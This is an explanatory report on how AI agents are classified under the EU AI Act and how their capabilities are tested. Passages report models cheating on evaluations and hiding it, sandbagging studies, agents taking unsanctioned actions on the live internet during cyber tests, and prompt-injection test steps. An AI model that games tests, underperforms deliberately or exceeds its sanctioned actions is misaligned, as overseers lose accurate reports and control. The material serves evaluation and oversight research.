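Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the relevant articles as they stood on 27 July 2026, after the Omnibus. The first route to high-risk status, in Article 6(1), is based on product safety law and has two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale.

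The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This exception depends on what can go wrong, regardless of the purpose the provider intended. An agent that explains a surgical robot's menus would probably not be a safety component, while one that steers the instruments would be. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

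Most office agents will never be part of a regulated product, so the second route matters more for them. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Software in one of these areas is covered only if its specific use is listed. In employment, for instance, the list includes software that filters job applications but not software that advertises a company's working culture.

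Classification depends on a system's *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to apply this definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

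### The exemptions and the profiling rule

A system with a use on the Annex III list can still escape the category under Article 6(3) if it does not significantly threaten anyone's health, safety or rights. The provider does not have to measure that risk separately. It has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions, for which the European Commission gives examples:

| Condition | Example that qualifies | Similar system that does not |
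|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Finds interview times that suit applicants and recruiters | Labels application documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed report | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detects patterns in past decisions without replacing them | Checks anonymised hiring records for bias | Works out criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
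| Prepares for an assessment | Finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommends whether to grant the claim |

The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. As the right-hand column shows, a system loses the exemption once its output influences the substance of a decision about someone.

No exemption applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, finances, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict who will do a job well is. The rule protects anyone the system evaluates. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions would normally qualify for an exemption, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics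 of the recruiters who conduct the interviews.

The profiling rule only removes the exemption from the high-risk category for systems whose use Annex III already lists, so profiling does not make a system high-risk by itself. For example, an online shop can profile customers to choose which advertisements to show them without its system becoming high-risk, because Annex III does not list ordinary marketing.

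Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database, though the Omnibus reduced the information they have to enter there. Authorities can later overturn the decision.

### One office agent in three uses

Suppose a software vendor sells a general office agent that can read documents, search email, fill in spreadsheets and draft messages. A bank buys it after the rules have taken effect. The vendor is the provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* defines as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The bank is the deployer. The vendor's instructions, contracts and advertisements limit the agent to notes, correspondence and scheduling, and rule out using it for hiring or lending.

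The bank first uses the agent to summarise meetings. Annex III doesn't list this, so the agent is not high-risk. That could change if the summaries also rated how much each employee had contributed, because evaluating workers' performance is on the list.

Next, the personnel department gives the agent 200 CVs and asks it to rank the applicants. Evaluating candidates is on the list, and ranking them goes beyond a procedural or preparatory task. Ranking also involves predicting how well each person would do the job, which is profiling, so no exemption is available and this use is high-risk.

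The bank is now responsible for the agent. Under the current text of AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. The bank therefore has to document and assess an agent it did not build, and the vendor is no longer the provider of that particular system.

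The original provider must normally help the new one by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and giving access for tests, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The wording that makes the bank responsible for the ranking can therefore deprive it of the information it needs to make the ranking safe. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement on such information between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a vendor that has ruled out the use of its system in hiring has little reason to sign one.

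In the third use, a loan officer asks the agent to read a customer's bank statements and draft a decision on a mortgage. Evaluating a person's creditworthiness is on the list. The officer can rewrite or reject the draft, but the European Commission does not regard a specific recommendation as preparatory, even if a person makes the final decision. The agent also profiles the customer's finances. The use is therefore high-risk, and the bank is again the provider.

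Small changes to the task would alter this result, even if the agent's tools and skills stayed the same. If the loan were for a company, the use would fall outside the category, even if the agent checked the owner's personal finances to support the application. The draft guidelines also exclude special loans for holidays, on the grounds that these are not an essential service. If the officer had already decided and the agent only improved the wording of the letter, the exemption for finished human work would probably apply.

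The agent's legal category depends on the vendor's marketing as much as on the bank's behaviour. If the vendor had advertised the agent for all kinds of office work without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the agent would be high-risk from the day it went on sale. Terms of service that forbid using the agent for hiring would not change this if the advertisements showed it shortlisting candidates.

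| Use | Is this use high-risk? | Who is responsible if the vendor consistently excluded hiring and lending? | Who is responsible if the vendor sold the agent for any office work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising meetings | No | Vendor as provider and bank as deployer, without high-risk duties | Vendor as provider of a product that is high-risk because of its other uses |
| Ranking applicants | Yes | Bank, as the new provider | Vendor as provider, bank as deployer |
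| Drafting a mortgage decision | Yes | Bank, as the new provider | Vendor as provider, bank as deployer |

In the last column, even a bank that used the office agent only to summarise meetings would be using a high-risk product. For credit scores with several purposes, the Commission suggests a sensible limit, which is that the conformity assessment should cover only the high-risk purpose. Under the same limit, the office agent's meeting summaries would not need to be assessed.

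### When the user supplies the purpose

A test based on intended purpose suits products whose use is settled before sale. A provider of credit-scoring software knows what its customers will use it for. But the provider of an office agent sells a general ability to carry out instructions, and the user decides the purpose afterwards and may change it every few minutes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, accordingly finds that the purpose and risk category of agentic systems are harder to discern.

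The bank's agent ranked applicants after a single instruction, without any new tools or code changes. It isn't clear whether such an instruction "modifies the intended purpose" of a system under Article 25, because the Act also recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose. It looks like misuse if one recruiter pastes CVs into the agent against the bank's policy, but the bank has probably given the agent a new purpose if the personnel department builds its weekly shortlist around it. Many cases will fall between these two, and a bank that doesn't monitor its staff's instructions to the agent may become a provider without knowing it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

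An agent can also change the nature of a task while carrying it out. If the bank asks for help filling a vacancy, the agent might book interviews, which is exempt, and then decide to save time by inviting the strongest applicants first. It would then be ranking people, which is not exempt, even though neither the bank nor the vendor, which sold a scheduling tool, described that as the purpose.

The draft guidelines partly address this problem by treating linked components as one system. If one agent schedules interviews and another scores the applicants, the scheduler loses its exemption when their combined output influences who gets the job. This prevents a provider from splitting a hiring tool into parts that look harmless on their own. But the draft is inconsistent about how far this rule extends. One paragraph applies it to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.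 Another can be read as denying the exemption to any component of an agentic system used in a listed area. On that reading, two agents that only booked interviews and confirmed professional licences would be high-risk, even though the Commission exempts each function when a separate system performs it.

The rule on broadly marketed systems makes the category depend partly on capability. According to the European Commission, a general system is especially likely to count as high-risk if listed uses are feasible and foreseeable given what it can do. Almost any agent that reads documents and writes text can rank applicants, so vendors have a strong reason to exclude hiring and lending in all their materials. Two identical agents can therefore fall into different categories if one vendor words its exclusions more carefully. Customers who use an agent for an excluded purpose then become its providers,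 even though they usually know less about it than the vendor does.

Human approval matters much less here than in schemes that grade autonomy. A manager's sign-off moves the purchasing assistant down a scope on the AWS matrix, but the Commission holds that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so cannot take it out of the high-risk category. At most, it can help a provider show that the system performs only a procedural or preparatory task. This avoids rewarding approval steps that are mere formalities. In one of the Commission's examples, a background-check tool's "high risk" labels can push applicants down the list before anyone reads their files, even though the process officially includes human review.

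The disadvantage is that the category does not reflect how independently an agent acts. An agent that sends rejection letters unprompted and one that suggests a ranking to a careful recruiter are both high-risk. The Act requires human oversight for both, but someone has to work out separately how much each needs.

### How often the category is unclear

In 2023, the appliedAI Institute, a German nonprofit, tried to classify 106 AI systems used by companies. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not classify the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study used drafts of the Act and predates the guidelines and the Omnibus, so 40% is a poor estimate of the share of unclear cases today. It also came before companies began to use general agents widely, so it is probably less informative about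 those agents than about software with one fixed job.

In the Omnibus, the legislators admitted that the original definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified, and that it risked making the category too broad. The Act required the Commission to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but even the draft appeared more than three months late. The draft's chapter on Annex III is more than 140 pages long. Its many worked examples will settle a lot of ordinary cases, but most describe a system with a single, stated purpose.

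South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also has a category that depends on use. A system is "high-impact" if it operates in a listed area, such as energy, medical devices, hiring or loan screening, and can seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. In the EU, by contrast, a listed use is high-risk unless the provider can justify an exemption. Under the Korean law, the company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. Under either law, the bank would have to recognise that its office agent had become a hiring tool before it could ask anyone for a ruling.

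### Purpose or capability

The main argument for classifying by purpose is that it identifies who may be harmed. An agent that ranks 200 suppliers of printer paper and one that ranks 200 job applicants could have the same model, tools and capability tags, but only the second can unfairly deny someone a job. When deciding whether to add a use to Annex III, the Commission must consider whether people can avoid the system, how much they depend on the result, how much power the deployer has over them and whether anyone can reverse the outcome, none of which an assessor can learn from a list of tools.

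Classifying systems by purpose also covers weak systems that make important decisions. A small statistical model that scores borrowers has no tools and would be far below any compute threshold, but an error in it could keep thousands of people from getting a mortgage. The European Commission also argues that listing specific uses is proportionate, because it spares most systems, even in sensitive areas, from unnecessary requirements.

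Those who favour classifying agents by capability, including Khoo and colleagues and AIUC, worry about failures that can happen in any use. For example, a prompt injection in a calendar invitation might get the office agent to forward confidential email while it is summarising meetings. Summarising meetings is not on the Annex III list, so the high-risk rules would not require a test for this attack. ARC's baseline and AIUC-1's security requirements, however, cover it whatever the agent's job is. OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds are based on the same concern.

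Giving an agent a new tool or a higher spending limit also leaves its legal category unchanged if its job is not on the list, as with the purchasing assistant. The Commission may add uses to the list, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already there. Buying office equipment belongs to none of these areas, so legislators would have to amend the Act to cover it.

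A law based on what agents can do might put nearly all general agents in the top category, because they can do so many things. A company that only wanted meeting notes would then have to check its agent for bias in hiring. A law based on purpose can distinguish note-taking from hiring, as long as the purpose is described honestly. Capability is harder to hide with careful wording, because a tester can check whether an agent can send money, however its vendor advertises it.

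The European Parliament's research service notes that the Act regulates general-purpose models by capability, so the EU already combines the two approaches. The EU has also given agentic AI its own technology code. These codes show which kinds of system an assessment body is qualified to examine. The code affects who may assess an agent, but not whether the agent is high-risk.

The law that combines purpose and capability most directly is a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider may not supply a system intended to produce such material. It also may not supply one whose design or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless adequate safeguards reliably prevent it, so a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough.

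A similar rule for high-risk uses would make the office agent's vendor responsible for its use in hiring unless the agent reliably declined to rank applicants. This would leave the duty with the company that knows most about the agent. But reliable refusal would be difficult to build, because a request to rank CVs closely resembles a request to sort any other documents. A filter strict enough to stop every disguised ranking request would probably block much ordinary office work, and recruiters could get around a looser one by rephrasing their requests.

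## Testing what an agent can do

Many categories are based on weaker evidence than a test of what the agent can do. A reviewer may have, from weakest to strongest, the developer's declaration, a list of the agent's tools and permissions, results from attempts to make the deployed agent perform each action, or results from tests that try to bring out the underlying model's best performance.

Suppose a company has an agent that analyses sales. It queries a sales database, writes short Python programs to process the results, and draws charts.

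### Declarations and inventories

The agent's developers state on a form that it reads sales data and makes charts. ARC and AIUC-1 both call for this kind of information, which takes little effort to provide and helps a reviewer decide what to examine. But developers tend to describe what they built an agent to do, while its capability tags depend on what it could do. They can misstate its capabilities without meaning to mislead anyone.

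Questioning a model is a poor substitute for testing the agent built on it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers about imagined situations do not reveal how the agent will act. The agent works inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, and real situations contain far more detail than a question does. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is preliminary, and the results of one large experiment count against its argument. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Gringras compared six models in four configurations and found that the scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the test format stayed the same. However, that result concerns how safely a model behaves. What an agent can do still depends on its scaffold, since a model without tools cannot send an email,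 whatever its answers.

An inventory is better evidence because someone other than the developers can compare it with the system's settings. AIUC suggests making it more informative than a list of tool names by including the largest payment an agent can make, how quickly it can make payments, how many sensitive records it can read, whom it can contact outside the organisation, and how long staff would need to detect and reverse a mistake. To assess autonomy, a reviewer can inspect the agent's code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes this as a preliminary check that takes few resources but can't show how the agent and its user interact.

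The sales agent's inventory lists a database tool and a code-execution tool. Both entries are accurate, but a Python program can normally do whatever the computer account running it can do. Unless someone has restricted that account, the program may be able to open network connections, read other departments' files, find stored passwords and install more software. If the program can reach the company's mail server, the agent can send email even though the inventory lists no email tool.

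An agent can do many kinds of work with only a few tools. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models a command line and Python for tasks ranging from repairing software to advanced mathematics. A capable model can also make its own tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's models built or repaired their own tools during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models. An inventory therefore lists the tools an agent starts with, but evaluators have to run tests to find out what the agent can do with them.

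### Attempting each action

A tester could examine the sales agent in the following order, which combines AIUC's recommendations with ordinary security testing.

1. **Record the configuration.** The tester notes the model version, instructions, tools, accounts, permissions, memory and limits, then sets up a copy with invented data. The copy needs the same permissions as the live agent, or the results will apply only to the copy.
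2. **List the actions to attempt.** ARC's 13 capabilities are a better starting point than the inventory, because they include actions that the developers never considered. For the sales agent, the tester might try to email an outsider, change a sales record, read personnel files and install software.
3. **Test the tools without the model.** The tester writes a program that tries to contact an outside server, list every readable file and find passwords, and runs it through the agent's code tool.
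4. **Ask the agent to perform each action.** The tester starts with a plain request, then presents the action as a necessary part of an analysis, and finally hides the instruction in a sales record. If other agents can send this one work, the tester also tries going through them.
5. **Check the result outside the agent.** The outside server's log shows whether a message arrived, and the database shows whether a record changed. AIUC prefers records of tool calls, permissions and consequences to a model's account of its own reasoning, which may not match what it did.
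6. **Repeat the attempts and assign the tags.** The tester records the number of attempts as well as the successes. If the company then blocks an action, the tester repeats the earlier steps to confirm that the block works.

AIUC also recommends testing whether staff can pause the agent, withdraw its access and recover from its mistakes.

The third and fourth steps test different things. If the tester's program can reach the outside server but the agent refuses to contact it, the agent still has the action capability. The refusal depends on the model, which might respond differently to a different request. The company should assign the tag and use the refusal, if at all, only as evidence of how likely the agent is to act. If a firewall blocks the program, that is much stronger evidence that the agent lacks the capability, because it doesn't depend on how the model responds to a prompt. This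 evidence is still not conclusive, since a model that is good at finding software flaws may find one in the firewall.

Realistic tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, AISI compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It allowed internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. An isolated test would have prevented this, but would have hidden what the agents could do with a connection. A company can reduce this trade-off by building imitations of outside services, although these may not respond as the real ones would.

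### Bringing out a model's best performance

Testing a deployed agent shows what it does in its current configuration. But the thresholds in company safety frameworks concern what the model could do for a skilled and determined user, who may change the prompts, add tools and pay for more computation. Trying to bring out that level of performance in tests is called *elicitation*.

This is why a developer may test the same model in opposite ways for different purposes. For an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the model's handling of forbidden content at the lowest reasoning settings in use, which account for most conversations. It tested dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get what it calls an upper bound, but the result is an upper bound only for the prompts, tools and time that the testers used.

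A genuine success shows that a model can do a task. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens, forgotten an earlier discovery, refused the request or been unlucky.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a July experiment that traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games to lost memory. The official testing software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The software also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

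The benchmark's designers chose simple software so that they could compare models fairly and see where they are weak. OpenAI has a commercial interest in better scores. But the higher score is the relevant one for a test of dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI offers both settings to its customers and anyone misusing the model could turn them on.

Token budgets can matter as much as memory. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of tasks. They raised the token limit, had the models summarise long histories, and allowed up to 999 answers per run. Each model ran each task ten times, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were correct. The table compares the usual and larger budgets.

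| Tasks | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench: command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
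| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics set had only 12 tasks. The software gains were small because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Medical scores had levelled off within the small usual budget, so the extra tokens added almost nothing.

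Feedback also changed the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised their scores by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Testers should therefore give the model the feedback that a real user would have. Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out immediately whether an attempt worked, but someone designing a biological weapon may have to wait for the results of a laboratory experiment.

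For about 8% of AISI's own hacking tasks, models succeeded only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated that leading models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and roughly 14 hours when given 50 million. A tester who used the smaller budget could easily have placed a model below a capability threshold that it would meet with the larger one.

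Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore excludes the longest tasks first, and those tasks may matter most for a dangerous-capability threshold. One of AISI's simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

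More computation doesn't always improve an agent's performance. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) made agents keep working until they had used a set number of tokens. Most improved at first, then levelled off or got worse, while some fluctuated or got worse from the start. Testers should therefore run agents at several token budgets and plot the scores. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

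Better scaffolds also take work to build. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two models in one study and put less effort into scaffolds for the others. The measured differences between models may therefore partly reflect the testers' time. Strong models can now do some of this work for weaker ones. In 72 runs reported in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the scaffolds they built produced large and reliable gains, although stronger recipients had less room to improve.

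Models may also recognise tests or underperform on purpose, and OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 has a section on "metagaming", or playing to the test. Further training can sometimes recover abilities that prompts do not. Researchers study this with "password-locked" models, trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), adjusting the internal activity of eleven such models recovered the hidden skill about as well as further training did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also found that training worked, but warns that an artificial password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals.

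### When a success isn't genuine

Tests can overstate capability too, because a model may get the required result by exploiting a fault in the test. AISI defines cheating as taking an action outside the scope of the task. Every model AISI has tested for cheating attempted it, and questioning the models did not reliably reveal it.

METR had this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated:

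| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the highest figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. Discarding the attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR (2026) gives the middle estimate a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours and does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

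Testers can reasonably count cheating as failure if they want to know whether a model can do the task as intended. But a model that finds an unexpected way around a test has shown a different skill, which may matter more to someone assessing whether it can get past security controls. Testers therefore need to read the record of each surprising success and decide what it demonstrates.

### The arithmetic of failed attempts

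Even a well-designed test can miss a capability through bad luck. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances of another. Then:

chance that all *n* attempts fail = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A tester who makes only ten attempts will therefore miss the capability more often than not.

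The same formula shows how high the success rate could be after a run of failures. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no successes:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent succeeds in 0 of 20 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. At that confidence level, the tester can rule out a success rate of 20% but not one of 10%.

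| Attempts, all failures | Chance of this result if the true success rate is 5% | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | Almost zero | 1% |

A tester therefore needs 59 consecutive failures to bring the bound down to 5% and 299 to bring it down to 1%. This is practical when each attempt takes seconds, as when the sales agent tries to send a forbidden email, but much harder when each attempt is a simulated attack that lasts many hours. AISI has released a tool called optstop that helps testers continue tests whose results are uncertain and stop those whose estimates are already precise.

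A success rate estimated from a few attempts is imprecise, even when some of them succeed. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing only failures.

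Rare misbehaviour is easy to miss for the same reason. Agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of AISI's 122 runs in July. At that average rate, a set of ten runs would include no unsanctioned action about 43% of the time. Rates differed between models, with Mythos 5 accounting for most of the incidents, so a short test of another model would have been even less likely to catch one.

These calculations depend heavily on the attempts being independent. If the testing software deletes the agent's memory, that fault may cause all 20 attempts to fail, and another 200 would add almost no information. The 14% bound applies only to the success rate with the same model, prompts, tools and budget. A tester with a fixed number of attempts may learn more by dividing them among several scaffolds than by repeating one, although the simple formula then no longer gives a bound for each scaffold.

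A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker, who can try again. If each attempt costs $150 and succeeds 5% of the time, 59 attempts cost $8,850 and give a 95% chance of at least one success. Defenders may notice repeated attacks on a live network, but nobody would notice an attacker searching for a flaw in a private copy of the software. A threshold based only on single-attempt success would not distinguish between these two cases.

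### The UK cyber-range study

In a study published on 1 December 2026, AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network built for such tests, known as a cyber range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no planted route for attackers, and that its security controls were stronger. Constantin reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

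| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. By the same arithmetic as before, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate above about 78% under these conditions.

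AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the study measures what the models can do but doesn't show whether the public versions would carry out the same tasks. That is appropriate for a capability threshold, but a company classifying an agent built on Astra would need a separate test with the safeguards on.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several other limits. The range had automated security controls but no security team to watch and respond, so the study can't show whether the models would have escaped detection. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access.

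An error in AISI's setup also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they began as attackers who already had a foothold in the network. The study is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a protected network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

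These limits affect how far the results support OpenAI's classification. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can develop the zero-day exploits described in the first criterion, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests this second criterion almost directly. Both Astra models planned their own attacks, tested hypotheses and found routes that nobody had planted.

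The successes do not show the models' limits. Any model that completes every run gets the same perfect score, whether it barely manages the range or could defeat a much harder one. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also inconclusive. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### Setting a safety margin

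To set the safety margin that Caputo and colleagues recommend, a tester has to estimate how far a score could understate the model's real ability.

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind. The model solves 30 of 100 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 38%.

The tester then allows for better elicitation. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two cyber ranges and found that performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computation increased by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. If the model in this example gains 6 points with every tenfold increase, and a well-funded attacker could afford 100 times the tested budget, the tester adds 12 points:

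38% + 12 points = 50%

The model is at the threshold, even though its measured score is 20 points below it. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the trend continues beyond the tested budgets and leaves out gains from better scaffolds or further training. Testers can check the margin by improving the scaffold and seeing how much the score rises. If a serious effort adds little, they have a reason to use a smaller margin, though the model could still be underperforming deliberately.

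A developer that tests models at intervals also needs a margin for progress between tests. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 2.4 times in six months. A developer with a threshold at 40-hour tasks and a test every six months would need to act at about 17 hours:

alert level = 40 ÷ 2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 17 hours

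With a test every three months, the alert level could rise to about 26 hours. AISI based the 4.7-month estimate on a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, it found the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, so a developer that relied on the smaller budget could set its alert level too high.

Sometimes the measurement is too uncertain for such a calculation. METR's interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol would include almost any threshold a developer might choose. METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge a model when the main test fails, but it would be less helpful for a model that departs from the trend, which is where a threshold is most needed.

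Action capabilities usually don't need a numerical margin. The sales agent's code tool either can reach an outside server or can't, and a tester can often find out in a few minutes. If the tester can't find out, for example because the supplier won't provide a copy to test, the cautious choice is to assign the tag and require the controls that go with it.

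## How a wrong category leaves controls missing

Suppose a tester runs out of time and records that the sales agent cannot contact outside servers, when its code tool can. The review list will then leave out a firewall rule, a log of outgoing connections, and a test of whether a hidden instruction can make the agent send sales data to a stranger, so the agent will pass with every item complete.

The missing items form a set difference, which is what remains of one list after someone crosses off everything that also appears on another:

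control gap = controls(true properties) − controls(assigned properties)

Here *controls* is the lookup that turns an agent's properties into a list of required controls. Swapping the two lists gives the surplus controls that over-classification produces. One agent can have both a gap and a surplus. Suppose the tester also tags the sales agent for business transactions because it handles figures about money. The company will then install fraud checks on payments the agent can't make and still leave its outgoing connections open. The two lists could be equally long, so counting controls doesn't reveal the error.

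The subtraction works only if each control on the list includes its strength. "Monitoring" might mean a monthly look at some logs, or software that can stop the agent within seconds. A reviewer who treats these as the same control will find no gap where there is a large one. The team may also have installed some of the missing controls on its own initiative, so the agent's actual exposure can be smaller than the gap:

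exposure = control gap − controls that are in place anyway

### Four kinds of mistake

A *missed tag* removes every control attached to one capability. This happens when developers describe an agent's job instead of everything it can do, or when a scheme has no tag for the action. ARC, for example, has no tag for opening doors. Once someone notices the capability, the missing controls are easy to identify because they are all under one entry.

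With an *understated level*, the two lists have the same headings but different contents. On the AWS matrix, for instance, every scope has an identity control, but an ordinary login satisfies it only at the lower scopes. If a company assigns Scope 2 to a purchasing assistant that places orders unprompted, a reviewer will look for an identity control, find the login and mark the control as met.

An assessor classifies the *wrong unit* by examining a model, a single agent or a supplier's product when the danger comes from the whole deployment. In ARC, GovTech Singapore guards against one version of this mistake by advising teams to treat the whole system as having any capability that one of its agents has. Buyers make another version of the mistake when they accept a supplier's certificate as proof that their own deployment is safe. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that such documents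 can inform a buyer's checks but "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. The missing controls are usually those on the connections between parts, such as limits on the credentials that one agent passes to another.

A company that assumes the *wrong legal role* doesn't know it is responsible for some controls. The bank that used a general office agent to rank job applicants became the agent's provider under the EU's AI Act, but its lawyers might still regard it as only a deployer. The missing controls are then those the Act will require of providers but not of deployers, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The vendor may have done none of this work, because it never sold a hiring tool. AIUC-1 includes an optional control that would help, a document that divides responsibilities between a platform's supplier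 and the company that deploys an agent on it.

### A coding agent declared as a researcher

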